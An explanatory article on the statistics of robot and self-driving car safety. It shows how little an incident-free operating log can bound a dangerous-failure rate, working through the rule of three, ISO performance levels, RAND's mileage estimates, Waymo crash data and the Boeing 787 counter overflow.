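# Why incident-free operating logs cannot establish the safety of autonomous robots, and how the exposure needed for rare faults grows

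## What an incident-free log records and what a safety claim needs

An autonomous robot is a machine that moves and acts for long stretches without a person steering it. Warehouses, hospitals and factories run such robots close to people, so someone has to decide whether a given model is safe enough to work there. One kind of evidence is the operating log, the operator's record of hours run, stops, faults and accidents. A log is incident-free, or clean, when nobody has entered a harmful or dangerous event in it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, both encourage the use of operating experience in a safety argument. For rare faults, however, a clean log can support only a weak safety claim.

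In a hypothetical warehouse, ten mobile robots carry goods along aisles where people also walk. They run 20 hours a day for six weeks, which makes 10 × 20 × 42 = 8,400 robot-hours, and the log contains no incident. The usual inference from such a log is that the robots are safe.

A manager deciding whether to keep the robots or buy forty more needs an upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence, for the version about to go into service and the conditions where it will work. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per unit of operation, here per robot-hour. A dangerous failure is robot behaviour that could injure someone, whether or not anyone was hurt. "No incident in 8,400 hours" gives no such bound, and it applies only to the version and conditions in the building during those six weeks.

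### From a fault to an injury

Each robot navigates with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by laser. Suppose a bug in the driver software makes one lidar return stale data, repeating a scan from four seconds ago. This is a fault, meaning a defect or disturbance that can lead to wrong behaviour. The old scan shows an empty aisle, so the navigation software keeps the robot at full speed. The robot also has a safety function, a part meant to prevent harm when something goes wrong. In this case it is a protective stop, which should halt the robot when anything enters the zone ahead. But the stop uses the same lidar, so it does not trigger. The robot is now moving at full speed without being able to detect what is ahead, which is already a dangerous failure. It leads to an injury if a person stands in the path and cannot step aside in time.

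The log can stay clean for four different reasons. Perhaps no lidar ever returned stale data. Perhaps one did, and the protective stop worked because a check on the age of each scan caught the problem. Perhaps the stop failed and the robot kept driving on stale data, but the aisle was empty. Or perhaps a robot brushed past a picker and nobody recorded it. The first two reflect well on the robot, though in different ways. The third is luck, and the missing entry in the fourth is not evidence about the robot. A reader cannot tell from the clean log alone which of the four happened.

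A simple product shows how the four reasons combine. Suppose that staff make an entry only when a robot touches or nearly touches someone. Then

entries per robot-hour = f × (1 − c) × p × r

where f is the rate at which the fault arises, c is the probability that the safety function handles it (engineers call this coverage), p is the probability that a person is in the path when it does not, and r is the probability that someone records the event. The safety decision turns on f × (1 − c), the rate of dangerous failures. A clean log is evidence about the whole product, and any one small factor can keep the product small.

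In an invented example, stale data arises once in 200 robot-hours and the protective stop handles 95 per cent of cases. A person is in the path in one in twenty of the remaining cases, and staff record four out of five of those encounters. Over 8,400 robot-hours the fleet can expect 42 faults, 2.1 dangerous failures, about 0.1 encounters with a person and 0.084 log entries. If the events arrive independently, about 92 of every 100 such fleets would finish the six weeks with a clean log, despite averaging about two dangerous failures each. That is one dangerous failure per 4,000 robot-hours, a rate few people would accept in an aisle they had to walk down.

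A log full of entries could support a better argument than an empty one, which provides no data for estimating f and c. If the robots had stored every stale scan and every protective stop, and the operator could show that the stop handled 40 of 42 faults, a reader could begin to estimate both.

### What the hours count

Exposure is the amount of operation in which the event in question could have occurred. People count it in robot-hours for a warehouse fleet, in miles for a vehicle, and in demands for a safety function, where a demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. The choice of unit matters because a robot can run for hours without a demand. A night shift with no pickers on the floor adds hours to the log but may add no demands on the protective stop. If one robot's stop broke in week two, the stop could stay broken and the log incident-free until somebody next stepped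 in front of that robot.

Operating hours also differ in the conditions the robot meets. Its operational profile is the set of conditions it meets in use, with the frequency of each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle's operating conditions in much the same way, as a probability distribution over scenarios. In their illustrative example, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of what a vehicle meets in winter and 9 per cent in summer on the same city roads. A list of possible conditions without frequencies would miss this difference. They also treat the system itself as part of the context, so the relevance of the old record becomes uncertain after a software update, a retrained model or a hardware change. Six quiet weeks in the warehouse in May are evidence about quiet weeks with the software used in May, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to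 the Christmas rush or to the robot after its autumn update.

What an incident log contains also depends on how the developer defines "incident". Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger studied a ten-month test campaign with the Kelo AD, a mobile robot that disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps, in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, one of the few detailed public accounts of how developers test service robots. Because the light can harm people, the robot monitors its surroundings with cameras and switches the lamps off when a person comes near. The researchers analysed 16 incident reports from the campaign. An incident meant any issue, found while running a test, that required further action. A navigation bug that endangered nobody would therefore count, but a lamp that stayed lit too long in an empty room would count only if a tester noticed it and thought it needed fixing. If the company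 had counted only injuries, the list from the same ten months would have been different and very likely shorter.

The Kelo engineers also had a reporting tool that linked test runs to requirements, software bugs and known failure modes. They used it only occasionally, because annotating each run by hand took more time than a small team could spare. An operator whose contract depends on an incident-free record has less reason to write problems down than this team, which wanted to find faults.

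Much of that campaign also consisted of tests designed to create demands on the robot. Ortega and colleagues describe exploratory sessions in which a developer tried to find ways to break the robot, and test cases in which a desk or wall partly hid the person the cameras had to detect. The warehouse log contains only passive evidence, which comes from ordinary operation, where the tester does not choose what the robot meets. Fault injection is the opposite extreme. An engineer introduces a fault to see how the system responds, for instance by feeding old scans to a robot as it approaches a dummy in the aisle. One afternoon of these tests could place more demands on the protective stop under stale data than six weeks of carrying boxes.

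### How low a failure rate has to be

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions in five performance levels (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (IFA, 2017) sets out these ranges on a scale from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁸.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per failure |
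|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

The warehouse fleet's 8,400 robot-hours fall short of the smallest figure in the right-hand column.

PL d is the most important level for industrial robots. ISO revised its robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reviews the final draft of Part 1, which covers the robot itself and divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm per second and a force of at most 50 newtons, and their safety functions need only PL b. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II. This includes most robots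 on moving bases, because the mass of the base then counts. Class II safety functions must reach PL d, either with an architecture that tolerates a single fault or with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, about one in 2.3 million hours. The standard also accepts equivalents on a parallel scale, the safety integrity levels. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025), a commentary from the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, gives the same PL d requirement and failure rate for the published edition.

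Part 2, on complete robot installations, assigns a default level to each function. In the excerpt in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a protective stop needs PL d and an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, needs PL c. A designer may depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these levels as informative, but ISO (2025) lists it as normative, meaning binding, in the contents of Part 2. Both parts have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume conformity with the legal safety requirements they cover.

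ISO excludes the mobility of robots on mobile platforms and driverless trucks from the scope of Part 2, so ISO 10218 would apply to an arm on top of a warehouse robot but not to the robot's travel down the aisle. The relevant standard for travel is ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, and ISO (2023) lists the "autonomous mobile robot" as an example of such a truck. This standard also sets requirements for individual safety functions. Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) mentions performance levels for the detection of people and for the braking system, and ANSI, the American standards institute, adds that the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. PL d, the default for a protective stop on an industrial robot, is a reasonable benchmark for the warehouse example, though it comes from the standard for industrial robots.

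Each of these figures applies to a single safety function, not to a whole robot. IFA stresses that a machine can easily have several safety functions, and that the required level may differ between them even where they share hardware. Designers set the level for each function by asking whether the injury would be reversible, how often people are in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the designer must also specify the event that triggers each function and how often such demands arise. If a warehouse robot drops a crate on someone's foot, its protective stop has not failed, and a PL d rating for the stop does not measure how often crates fall. In these standards, "dangerous failure" means only that the safety function can no longer act, which may hurt nobody until the next demand.

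Designers normally calculate the rates in the table from the expected lifetimes of components, the quality of the self-tests, the structure's tolerance to faults and the precautions against one cause disabling two channels at once, not from operating logs of complete robots. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition accepts reliable field data on component lifetimes when better sources are lacking, provided the data come from identical components in similar applications. For software faults, the standard prescribes development and testing measures that are stricter at higher levels, but its software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A protective stop with a correctly calculated PL d rating can still depend on its developers having caught a software fault such as the driver bug that froze the lidar.

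## Calculating what a clean log rules out and how much operation a target needs

A clean log can rule out high failure rates, because a robot that failed often would probably have failed at least once in the logged period. No amount of clean operation can prove that the rate is zero. The lowest rate a log can rule out depends on the exposure and the confidence level required.

### The bound from a record with no failures

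Call the failure rate λ, and suppose that every robot-hour carries the same small chance λ of a dangerous failure, whatever happened in earlier hours. A robot gets through one hour without a failure with probability 1 − λ, and through T hours with probability (1 − λ)ᵀ, which for small λ is almost exactly exp(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. For 95 per cent confidence, the analyst looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

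exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 = 2.996, and λ = 3.0 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate consistent with the data at the stated confidence level.

For the warehouse fleet, T is 8,400 robot-hours and the bound is 3.6 in 10,000 per hour, or one dangerous failure in 2,800 hours. The ten robots will run 73,000 hours in the next year if they keep the same schedule, so the log is compatible with up to about 26 dangerous failures in that year. If the manager buys forty more robots, that number rises to about 130. These figures are not forecasts, since the robots may fail far less often than the bound, but the log alone does not justify promising that they will.

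This bound is also optimistic, because it assumes that every dangerous failure would have produced a log entry. In the earlier stale-data example, only 4 per cent of dangerous failures reached the log. At that rate, the 8,400 hours provide only as much evidence as 336 hours with complete records. The bound rises to one dangerous failure in about 112 hours, or some 650 in the next year. To claim the lower figure, an operator has to show that the robots record every dangerous failure, including those in empty aisles. The warehouse calculations below assume that they do.

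### What the formula assumes

The formula needs a constant failure rate, independent failures and an unchanged system. Software bugs can fit a constant rate even though software does not wear out like a bearing, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a NASA Langley paper. A program responds correctly or incorrectly to each input, but its surroundings supply the inputs more or less at random, so wrong outputs also occur at random. The rate therefore depends on both the software and the building. If it varied during the six weeks, the bound would still hold for the average over those weeks, but not for the Christmas rush. Butler and Finelli add that a failure probability that changes over time requires more testing, because testers have to estimate it for each period of interest.

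Failures are not independent when one cause affects several robots. Suppose the ten robots take their maps from one server, and a corrupted map sends all of them into an area reserved for people. At 20 hours a day for 42 days, this fault had 840 hours in which to appear, and adding up the hours of ten robots does not increase that number. The clean log is still consistent with about 26 corrupted maps in the next year, each of which could put ten robots in the wrong place.

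After a software update, or any other change that could affect the failure rate, T strictly speaking resets to zero unless the operator has a separate argument for counting the earlier hours.

### What 95 per cent confidence means

The percentage in a 95 per cent confidence bound describes how often the procedure would give a correct bound over many repetitions. It is not the probability that the true failure rate lies below the bound calculated from a particular set of data, because once the data are in, the rate either lies below that bound or it does not. Kalra and Paddock make this distinction in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation.

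Suppose a supplier has sold a thousand ten-robot fleets, each of which fails on average once in 2,500 robot-hours, which is worse than the bound of one in 2,800. About 35 of these fleets would still finish their first six weeks without a failure, and the claim that they have at most 3.6 failures per 10,000 robot-hours would be false for all 35. Calculating the probability that a particular fleet meets the bound requires prior evidence about how often such fleets tend to fail, which the log does not contain.

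The supplier could also put any of those 35 clean logs in a sales brochure. The rule of three is valid only if the log was chosen before anyone knew its outcome, so a buyer should ask how many other fleets the supplier runs and what happened in them. Counting from the day after the last incident causes a similar problem, since any fleet has a clean record if the count starts late enough.

The bound also depends on the confidence level chosen. Kalra and Paddock note that 95 and 99 per cent are widely used, but that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. At 50 per cent the multiplier falls from 3.0 to 0.69, and the same six weeks yield a bound of 0.8 in 10,000 per hour. At 99 per cent the multiplier is 4.6 and the bound is 5.5 in 10,000 per hour. Two suppliers with identical logs could therefore correctly calculate failure-rate bounds that differ by a factor of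 more than six.

### How much clean operation a target needs

Rearranging the formula gives the exposure needed to support a target rate: T = 3.0 / λ. The table applies it at 95 per cent confidence to robots that work 20 hours a day.

| Target: dangerous failures per hour | Clean robot-hours needed | Time for the ten-robot fleet | Robots needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | fewer than 1 |
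| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | about 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.1 years | about 41 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 41 years | about 410 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 410 years | about 4,100 |

The exposure required is inversely proportional to the target rate, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as much operation. Better analysis of the clean log cannot reduce this requirement, because under the stated assumptions T is the only relevant number in the log. A second clean six weeks would halve the warehouse bound to 1.8 in 10,000. Dividing the original bound by ten would take 60 clean weeks in total, and dividing it by a hundred would take eleven and a half years. ISO 10218 accepts a ceiling of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the safety functions of larger robots. Showing that a single function meets that ceiling would take 6.8 million clean hours,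 or 93 years of this fleet's operation.

A fleet that fails once in a million hours has a 99 per cent chance of finishing six weeks without a failure. The chance is 92 per cent for a fleet that fails once in 100,000 hours, and still 43 per cent for one that fails once in 10,000 hours. A manager therefore learns little from a clean log about which of the three fleets she has bought, although the worst fails a hundred times as often as the best.

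The exposures in the table are also minimums because they assume no failures, and even good robots will fail fairly often in tests that long. A robot whose true rate is exactly one failure per million hours has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3.0 million hours without a failure. A robot with a tenth of that rate would still fail at least once in about one trial out of four.

### Records with a few failures

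A failure raises the bound by less than many people expect. Write m = λT for the expected number of failures. If one has occurred, the analyst asks for the value of m at which one failure or none would have had a 5 per cent chance:

exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.7

For two failures the bracket becomes 1 + m + m²/2, and m is 6.3. The value of m for the number of failures observed replaces the 3.0 in calculating either the bound or the hours needed. One dangerous failure in 8,400 hours would raise the warehouse bound from 3.6 to 5.6 in 10,000. A target of one in a million would need 4.7 million hours with one failure, or 6.3 million with two.

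A log with one failure in nine and a half weeks therefore supports the same bound as a clean log of six weeks, provided nobody changed the robots during that time. A buyer who rejects the longer log because it contains a failure discards equally good evidence.

Estimating a failure rate takes far more exposure than bounding it. A fleet owner might need an estimate to compare two suppliers or to see whether a modification helped. The random variation in a count of x failures is about √x, so a 95 per cent interval extends roughly 1.96/√x, as a fraction of the estimate, on either side. A margin of 20 per cent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. At one failure in a million hours, this means 96 million robot-hours, which is 32 times as many as the clean-log bound requires and about 1,300 years of operation for the warehouse fleet. A lower failure rate would require proportionally more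 hours. Halving the margin to 10 per cent quadruples the number of failures needed to 384.

### Life-critical software

Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to systems such as flight controls, which may be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers who ran one unit until it failed would wait about 1.14 million years on average. With ten units they would wait 114,000 years, and with 10,000 units 114 years. A single observed failure would still leave large statistical errors, so a convincing test would take longer. Because fault-tolerant systems were expensive, testers could rarely afford more than ten units, so Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not quantify reliability at this level.

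Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid such long tests. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the probability that one program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.0008 after six. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this decline and estimated that the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

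Testing redundant programs separately can support a low failure rate for the whole system only if the programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong together, and each program fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the system's failure rate is about 3 in 100 million per hour, and testers can support that figure by testing each program for a feasible time and combining the results. But programmers can make the same mistakes. In Butler and Finelli's example, coincident errors occur once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often as independence predicts. A year of continuous testing, which is 8,760 hours and close to the exposure in the warehouse log, would most likely show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found enough coincident errors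 to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. A robot maker who multiplies the failure rate of the navigation software by that of the protective stop also assumes independence, but in the warehouse robots the two share a lidar.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service. A program's exposure depends on the number of inputs it has processed, so a short test can sometimes cover many years' worth of them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet the flight-control requirement, while one that handles a single input a day would need about 16 months. They set this case aside because real-time control software runs many times a second and testers also have to check each answer. A protective stop that people trigger a few times a day is somewhat closer to the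 once-a-day system, but its software also has to process every scan between stops.

Their conclusion applies only partly to robots. They reserve the word "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours and call the range from one in a thousand to one in ten million "moderate". The whole scaling table above falls in the moderate range, and so does performance level d, the benchmark for a protective stop. Warehouse robots are also much cheaper than flight-control computers, and a large operator may run thousands. A fleet of that size can accumulate enough hours to check a target of one failure in a million hours, at least once it is already in operation. Ten robots running for six weeks would provide only about 1/360 of the hours needed.

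### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Kalra and Paddock did the corresponding calculation for cars, using American drivers as the benchmark. In 2013 those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The study gives the distance a self-driving fleet would have to cover for each outcome, at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
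|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| An estimate of its rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The upper row applies the rule of three, dividing 3.0 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The middle row uses the 96 events derived above. The bottom row also requires the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. With a 50 per cent chance, 5 billion miles would be enough for deaths. Smaller improvements take more miles to show, and a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion.

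A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5, 400 and about 500 years to cover the distances in the deaths column. Google's fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. The distances in the columns for injuries and crashes are shorter. The same 100 cars could drive 3.9 million miles in two months, but they would have to do so without any injuries, which Kalra and Paddock did not expect.

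The required distances have not changed since 2016, but fleets have grown. Waymo (2026), the company that continues Google's project, reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would still take 42 years.

### Waymo's record as a counter-example

Waymo's results are the best reason to think that operating records can be strong evidence of safety. The update it announced on 24 September 2026 covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, using police reports for passenger vehicles on surface streets and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. On its data page, Waymo reports 95 per cent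 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82 per cent, or roughly 183 crashes against 1,024.

These reductions are too large to be luck. Waymo computes its 95 per cent intervals for crash rates with the exact Poisson method, a refinement of the calculation above for small counts. For 3 crashes, this gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark of 58 is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is between about 85 and 99 per cent. The injury rate is based on many more events, so its random error is only about 15 per cent either way. The estimated reduction in serious crashes has also stayed close to the 92 per cent that Waymo (2026) reported in March, when it had data from 170 million miles.

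The company has an interest in the result, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar one using a different method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Per mile, the cars had 0.32 times as many crashes as human drivers (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40) and 0.19 times as many crashes with non-fatal injuries (0.11 to 0.32).

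The intervals are wider where events are scarce. Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with cyclists in that period, and the ratio to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The data are compatible with cars that hit cyclists about a third as often as human drivers do, or nearly four times as often. Waymo's newer and larger data set shows 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists, a difference that 50 million miles had been too few to establish.

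Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta through June 2026, and its data page lists a 100 per cent reduction for each city. These records differ in strength as evidence because the human crash rate would have produced a different number of serious crashes in each city. In Los Angeles it would have produced about 10, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 20,000. In Austin the expected number was about 3.6 and the chance of none about 3 per cent, just below the 5 per cent threshold behind the rule of three. In Atlanta the expected number was only 1.9, so human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of no serious crashes over the same distance.

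Waymo does not report deaths separately because even this fleet has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none.

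By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed with no deaths, but its record includes a death. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include a motorcyclist who rear-ended a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this one would count. With one death, the multiplier is 4.7, and a comparison with the national rate requires about 435 million miles. The fatal-crash rate that Teoh and colleagues give for human drivers is about twice the national rate, partly because they count each driver involved. At that rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's total mileage, so one would be a statistically significant improvement and two would narrowly miss significance. The result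 is unreliable because it depends on a single crash and on the choice of benchmark.

The Waymo record is strong evidence that in these cities, on surface streets, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The evidence is strong because the difference is large and human drivers have injury crashes often enough to give the comparison hundreds of expected events. A 20 per cent improvement would have been much harder to detect. The IIHS president, David Harkey, included the qualifier "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to new locations or other companies, and that crashing less often than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a car safe. The cars could also have a low crash total and still handle a particular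 condition badly, such as the freeway construction sites over which Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026.

The record also could not have informed the decision to start. Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year the public service opened there. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Phoenix, one serious crash per 10 million miles, 0.007 crashes would be expected over that distance, so a clean record was nearly certain for any car that drove about as well as a person. The evidence of 2026 exists because the company put the cars on the road years earlier on other grounds. Waymo itself describes this evidence as a check after deployment. Before deployment, it decides whether a given software release is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of tests. The 271.3 million miles also pool many releases, because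 splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part. They measure the programme over several years and do not establish whether next month's update is safe.

The warehouse operator can apply little of this example. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million vehicle-hours, roughly 1,300 times the hours in the warehouse log. Waymo runs more than 4,000 cars, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and federal rules require it to report crashes. Kristofer Kusano, a researcher at the company, says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the vehicles record every crash. The warehouse has ten robots and no benchmark, and its log entries depend on who happened to be watching.

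A small fleet can still copy the part of the method that works, counting something frequent. Suppose staff-driven trucks in the same aisles come within half a metre of a pedestrian once in 500 hours, and sensors log every such approach for both trucks and robots. At that rate, 8,400 robot-hours would produce about 17 close approaches. If the robots had none, the manager could be confident that they kept their distance better than the trucks did, in those aisles and over those weeks. She could not convert the result into an injury rate, because the failures that injure people may have causes that seldom produce a near miss. For example, a robot driving on stale lidar data might pass everyone at a proper distance until someone stands where the old scan shows empty floor.

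## Checking which conditions the log has exercised

The rule of three uses the number of hours in a log but not what happened during them. Before applying its bound to next year's operation, a buyer needs to know whether the robots have already operated under next year's conditions, how often each safety function had to act, how long the robots ran without a restart, and what the log could have failed to record.

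### Comparing the logged conditions with the intended use

The warehouse fleet logged its 8,400 robot-hours in May and June. Suppose the manager lists the conditions that could plausibly affect the robots and estimates each condition's share of operating time in the log and in the coming year.

| Condition | Share of logged hours | Share of next year's hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor near the loading doors | 1% | 6% | 6 |
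| Low sun shining into the aisles | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| More than five people in an aisle | 3% | 12% | 4 |
| Load close to the rated maximum | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Wireless network slow or absent | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Work in the new cold store | 0% | 20% | no limit |

The log includes only 84 robot-hours on wet floors, one per cent of the total, which is enough to rule out only dangerous failure rates above one per 28 hours on such floors. Next year the fleet will spend about 4,380 hours on wet floors, so the log is consistent with up to 156 dangerous failures there. The limit for the whole year was 26 when the mix of conditions was assumed to stay the same.

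The factor of six between those numbers is the ratio in the first row. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean log limits the expected number of failures over the logged hours to 3.0. In the worst case, all 3.0 would occur in the condition whose share will grow the most, so the bound for the intended use is the original bound multiplied by the largest ratio in the table. The ratio for the cold store has no limit, so the log gives no bound for a year in which the robots spend 14,600 hours there.

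Combinations of conditions can have much larger ratios. If wet floors, crowding and a slow network occur independently, the log contains about 45 seconds of all three together, while next year will contain more than five hours, and the ratio is 48. In practice the three may well be linked, for instance when a storm delays the trucks and the whole shift waits by the doors.

Some rows may turn out not to matter. If a braking test on wet concrete showed that water makes no difference, the manager could delete the first row. She could not have justified that from the 84 incident-free hours alone. Applying evidence from one set of conditions to another always requires an argument that the differences between them don't matter.

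Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, avoid mixing conditions by counting only the record from one "operational slice". Their example is urban driving on a dry day, at intersections with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. They count decisions made in a neighbouring speed band separately, which makes each sample smaller. If the manager divided her log into 20 equal slices, each would have 420 hours, enough to rule out only failure rates above one in 140 hours.

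### Counting the demands on each safety function

Hours are a poor measure for a safety function that seldom has to act. If a function has handled n demands without a failure, the corresponding bound on its probability of failure per demand, p, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this gives p = 3.0 / n, which is the rule of three again. An invented count for the warehouse shows how unevenly the same robots can exercise five functions over six weeks.

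| Safety function | Demands, all handled | Upper bound on failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop for a person ahead | 600 | 0.5% |
| Speed limit with a heavy load | 60 | 4.9% |
| Stop when the network connection drops | 12 | 22% |
| Emergency stop pressed by a person | 3 | 63% |
| Stop when the bumper touches something | 0 | 100% |

A log with zero demands on a function provides no evidence about whether the function works. The log would look the same if the factory had forgotten to connect the bumper switches on all ten robots. Even for the protective stop, the evidence is modest. At the same pace, the stop will face about 5,200 demands next year, and it would miss 26 of them if its failure rate is at the 0.5 per cent bound.

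The manager also has to decide what counts as one demand. In Salako and Muhammad's model, a demand is one decision by the safety software, however many camera images or laser readings went into it. A picker who stands in front of a robot for five seconds may appear in 50 scans, but they all show the same person in the same position. Treating them as 50 independent demands would make the bound look 50 times better than it is.

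A function can also have many demands while part of it has never acted. The protective stop, for example, includes a check on the age of each lidar scan, which matters only when the lidar returns stale data. If all 600 people stepped in front of robots whose lidar was working, the age check had no demands. The count therefore has to separate ordinary demands from those that coincide with a fault.

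Some of these gaps take little effort to close. If staff had pressed every robot's emergency stop once a week, they would have added 60 demands to the three in the table. With no failures, the bound would have fallen from 63 to 4.6 per cent.

### Faults that need long uninterrupted running

Adding up the hours of ten robots assumes that a fault is as likely in the first hour after a restart as in the thousandth. Some faults depend on how long a machine has been running, so total hours are the wrong measure for them.

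The Boeing 787 had such a fault. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive about it for all 787s (Federal Register, 2015). Each generator's electronic control unit contained a software counter that overflowed, meaning that it passed the largest number it could hold, after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then went into failsafe mode. If someone had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would go into failsafe mode together. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, whatever phase of flight it was in, and the crew could lose control.

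The directive does not describe the counter's design, but a signed 32-bit counter that advances every hundredth of a second overflows after just over 248 days. An ordinary choice of number format could therefore produce the fault.

Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA considered it urgent enough to skip the usual public comment period, and it ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days. It estimated that each shutdown would take one hour of work and cost 85 dollars per aircraft, with 28 aircraft on the US register. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with a requirement to install new software.

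Ten robots that run for 42 days accumulate 420 robot-days, but no robot has been on for longer than 42 days, so a fault that appears only after 248 days of continuous operation could not have occurred. Running a thousand robots for the same six weeks would not have revealed it either. If staff switch the robots off during the four idle hours each day, the longest uninterrupted run in the log is 20 hours.

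The log would have come closer to covering an overflow if the robots used a common format, an unsigned 32-bit counter of milliseconds, which overflows after 49.7 days. If the warehouse robots had stayed on since the first morning, their counters would overflow about eight days after the clean log ended. Robots switched on together would overflow at the same time, as the four generator units would have done.

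Other problems build up over time. A program may fail to release memory, a disk may fill with old maps, and dust may collect on a sensor window, where a restart will not remove it. A buyer should therefore ask for the longest uninterrupted run of every computer in the system, including the server that sends out the maps, and for the longest interval between cleanings or repairs.

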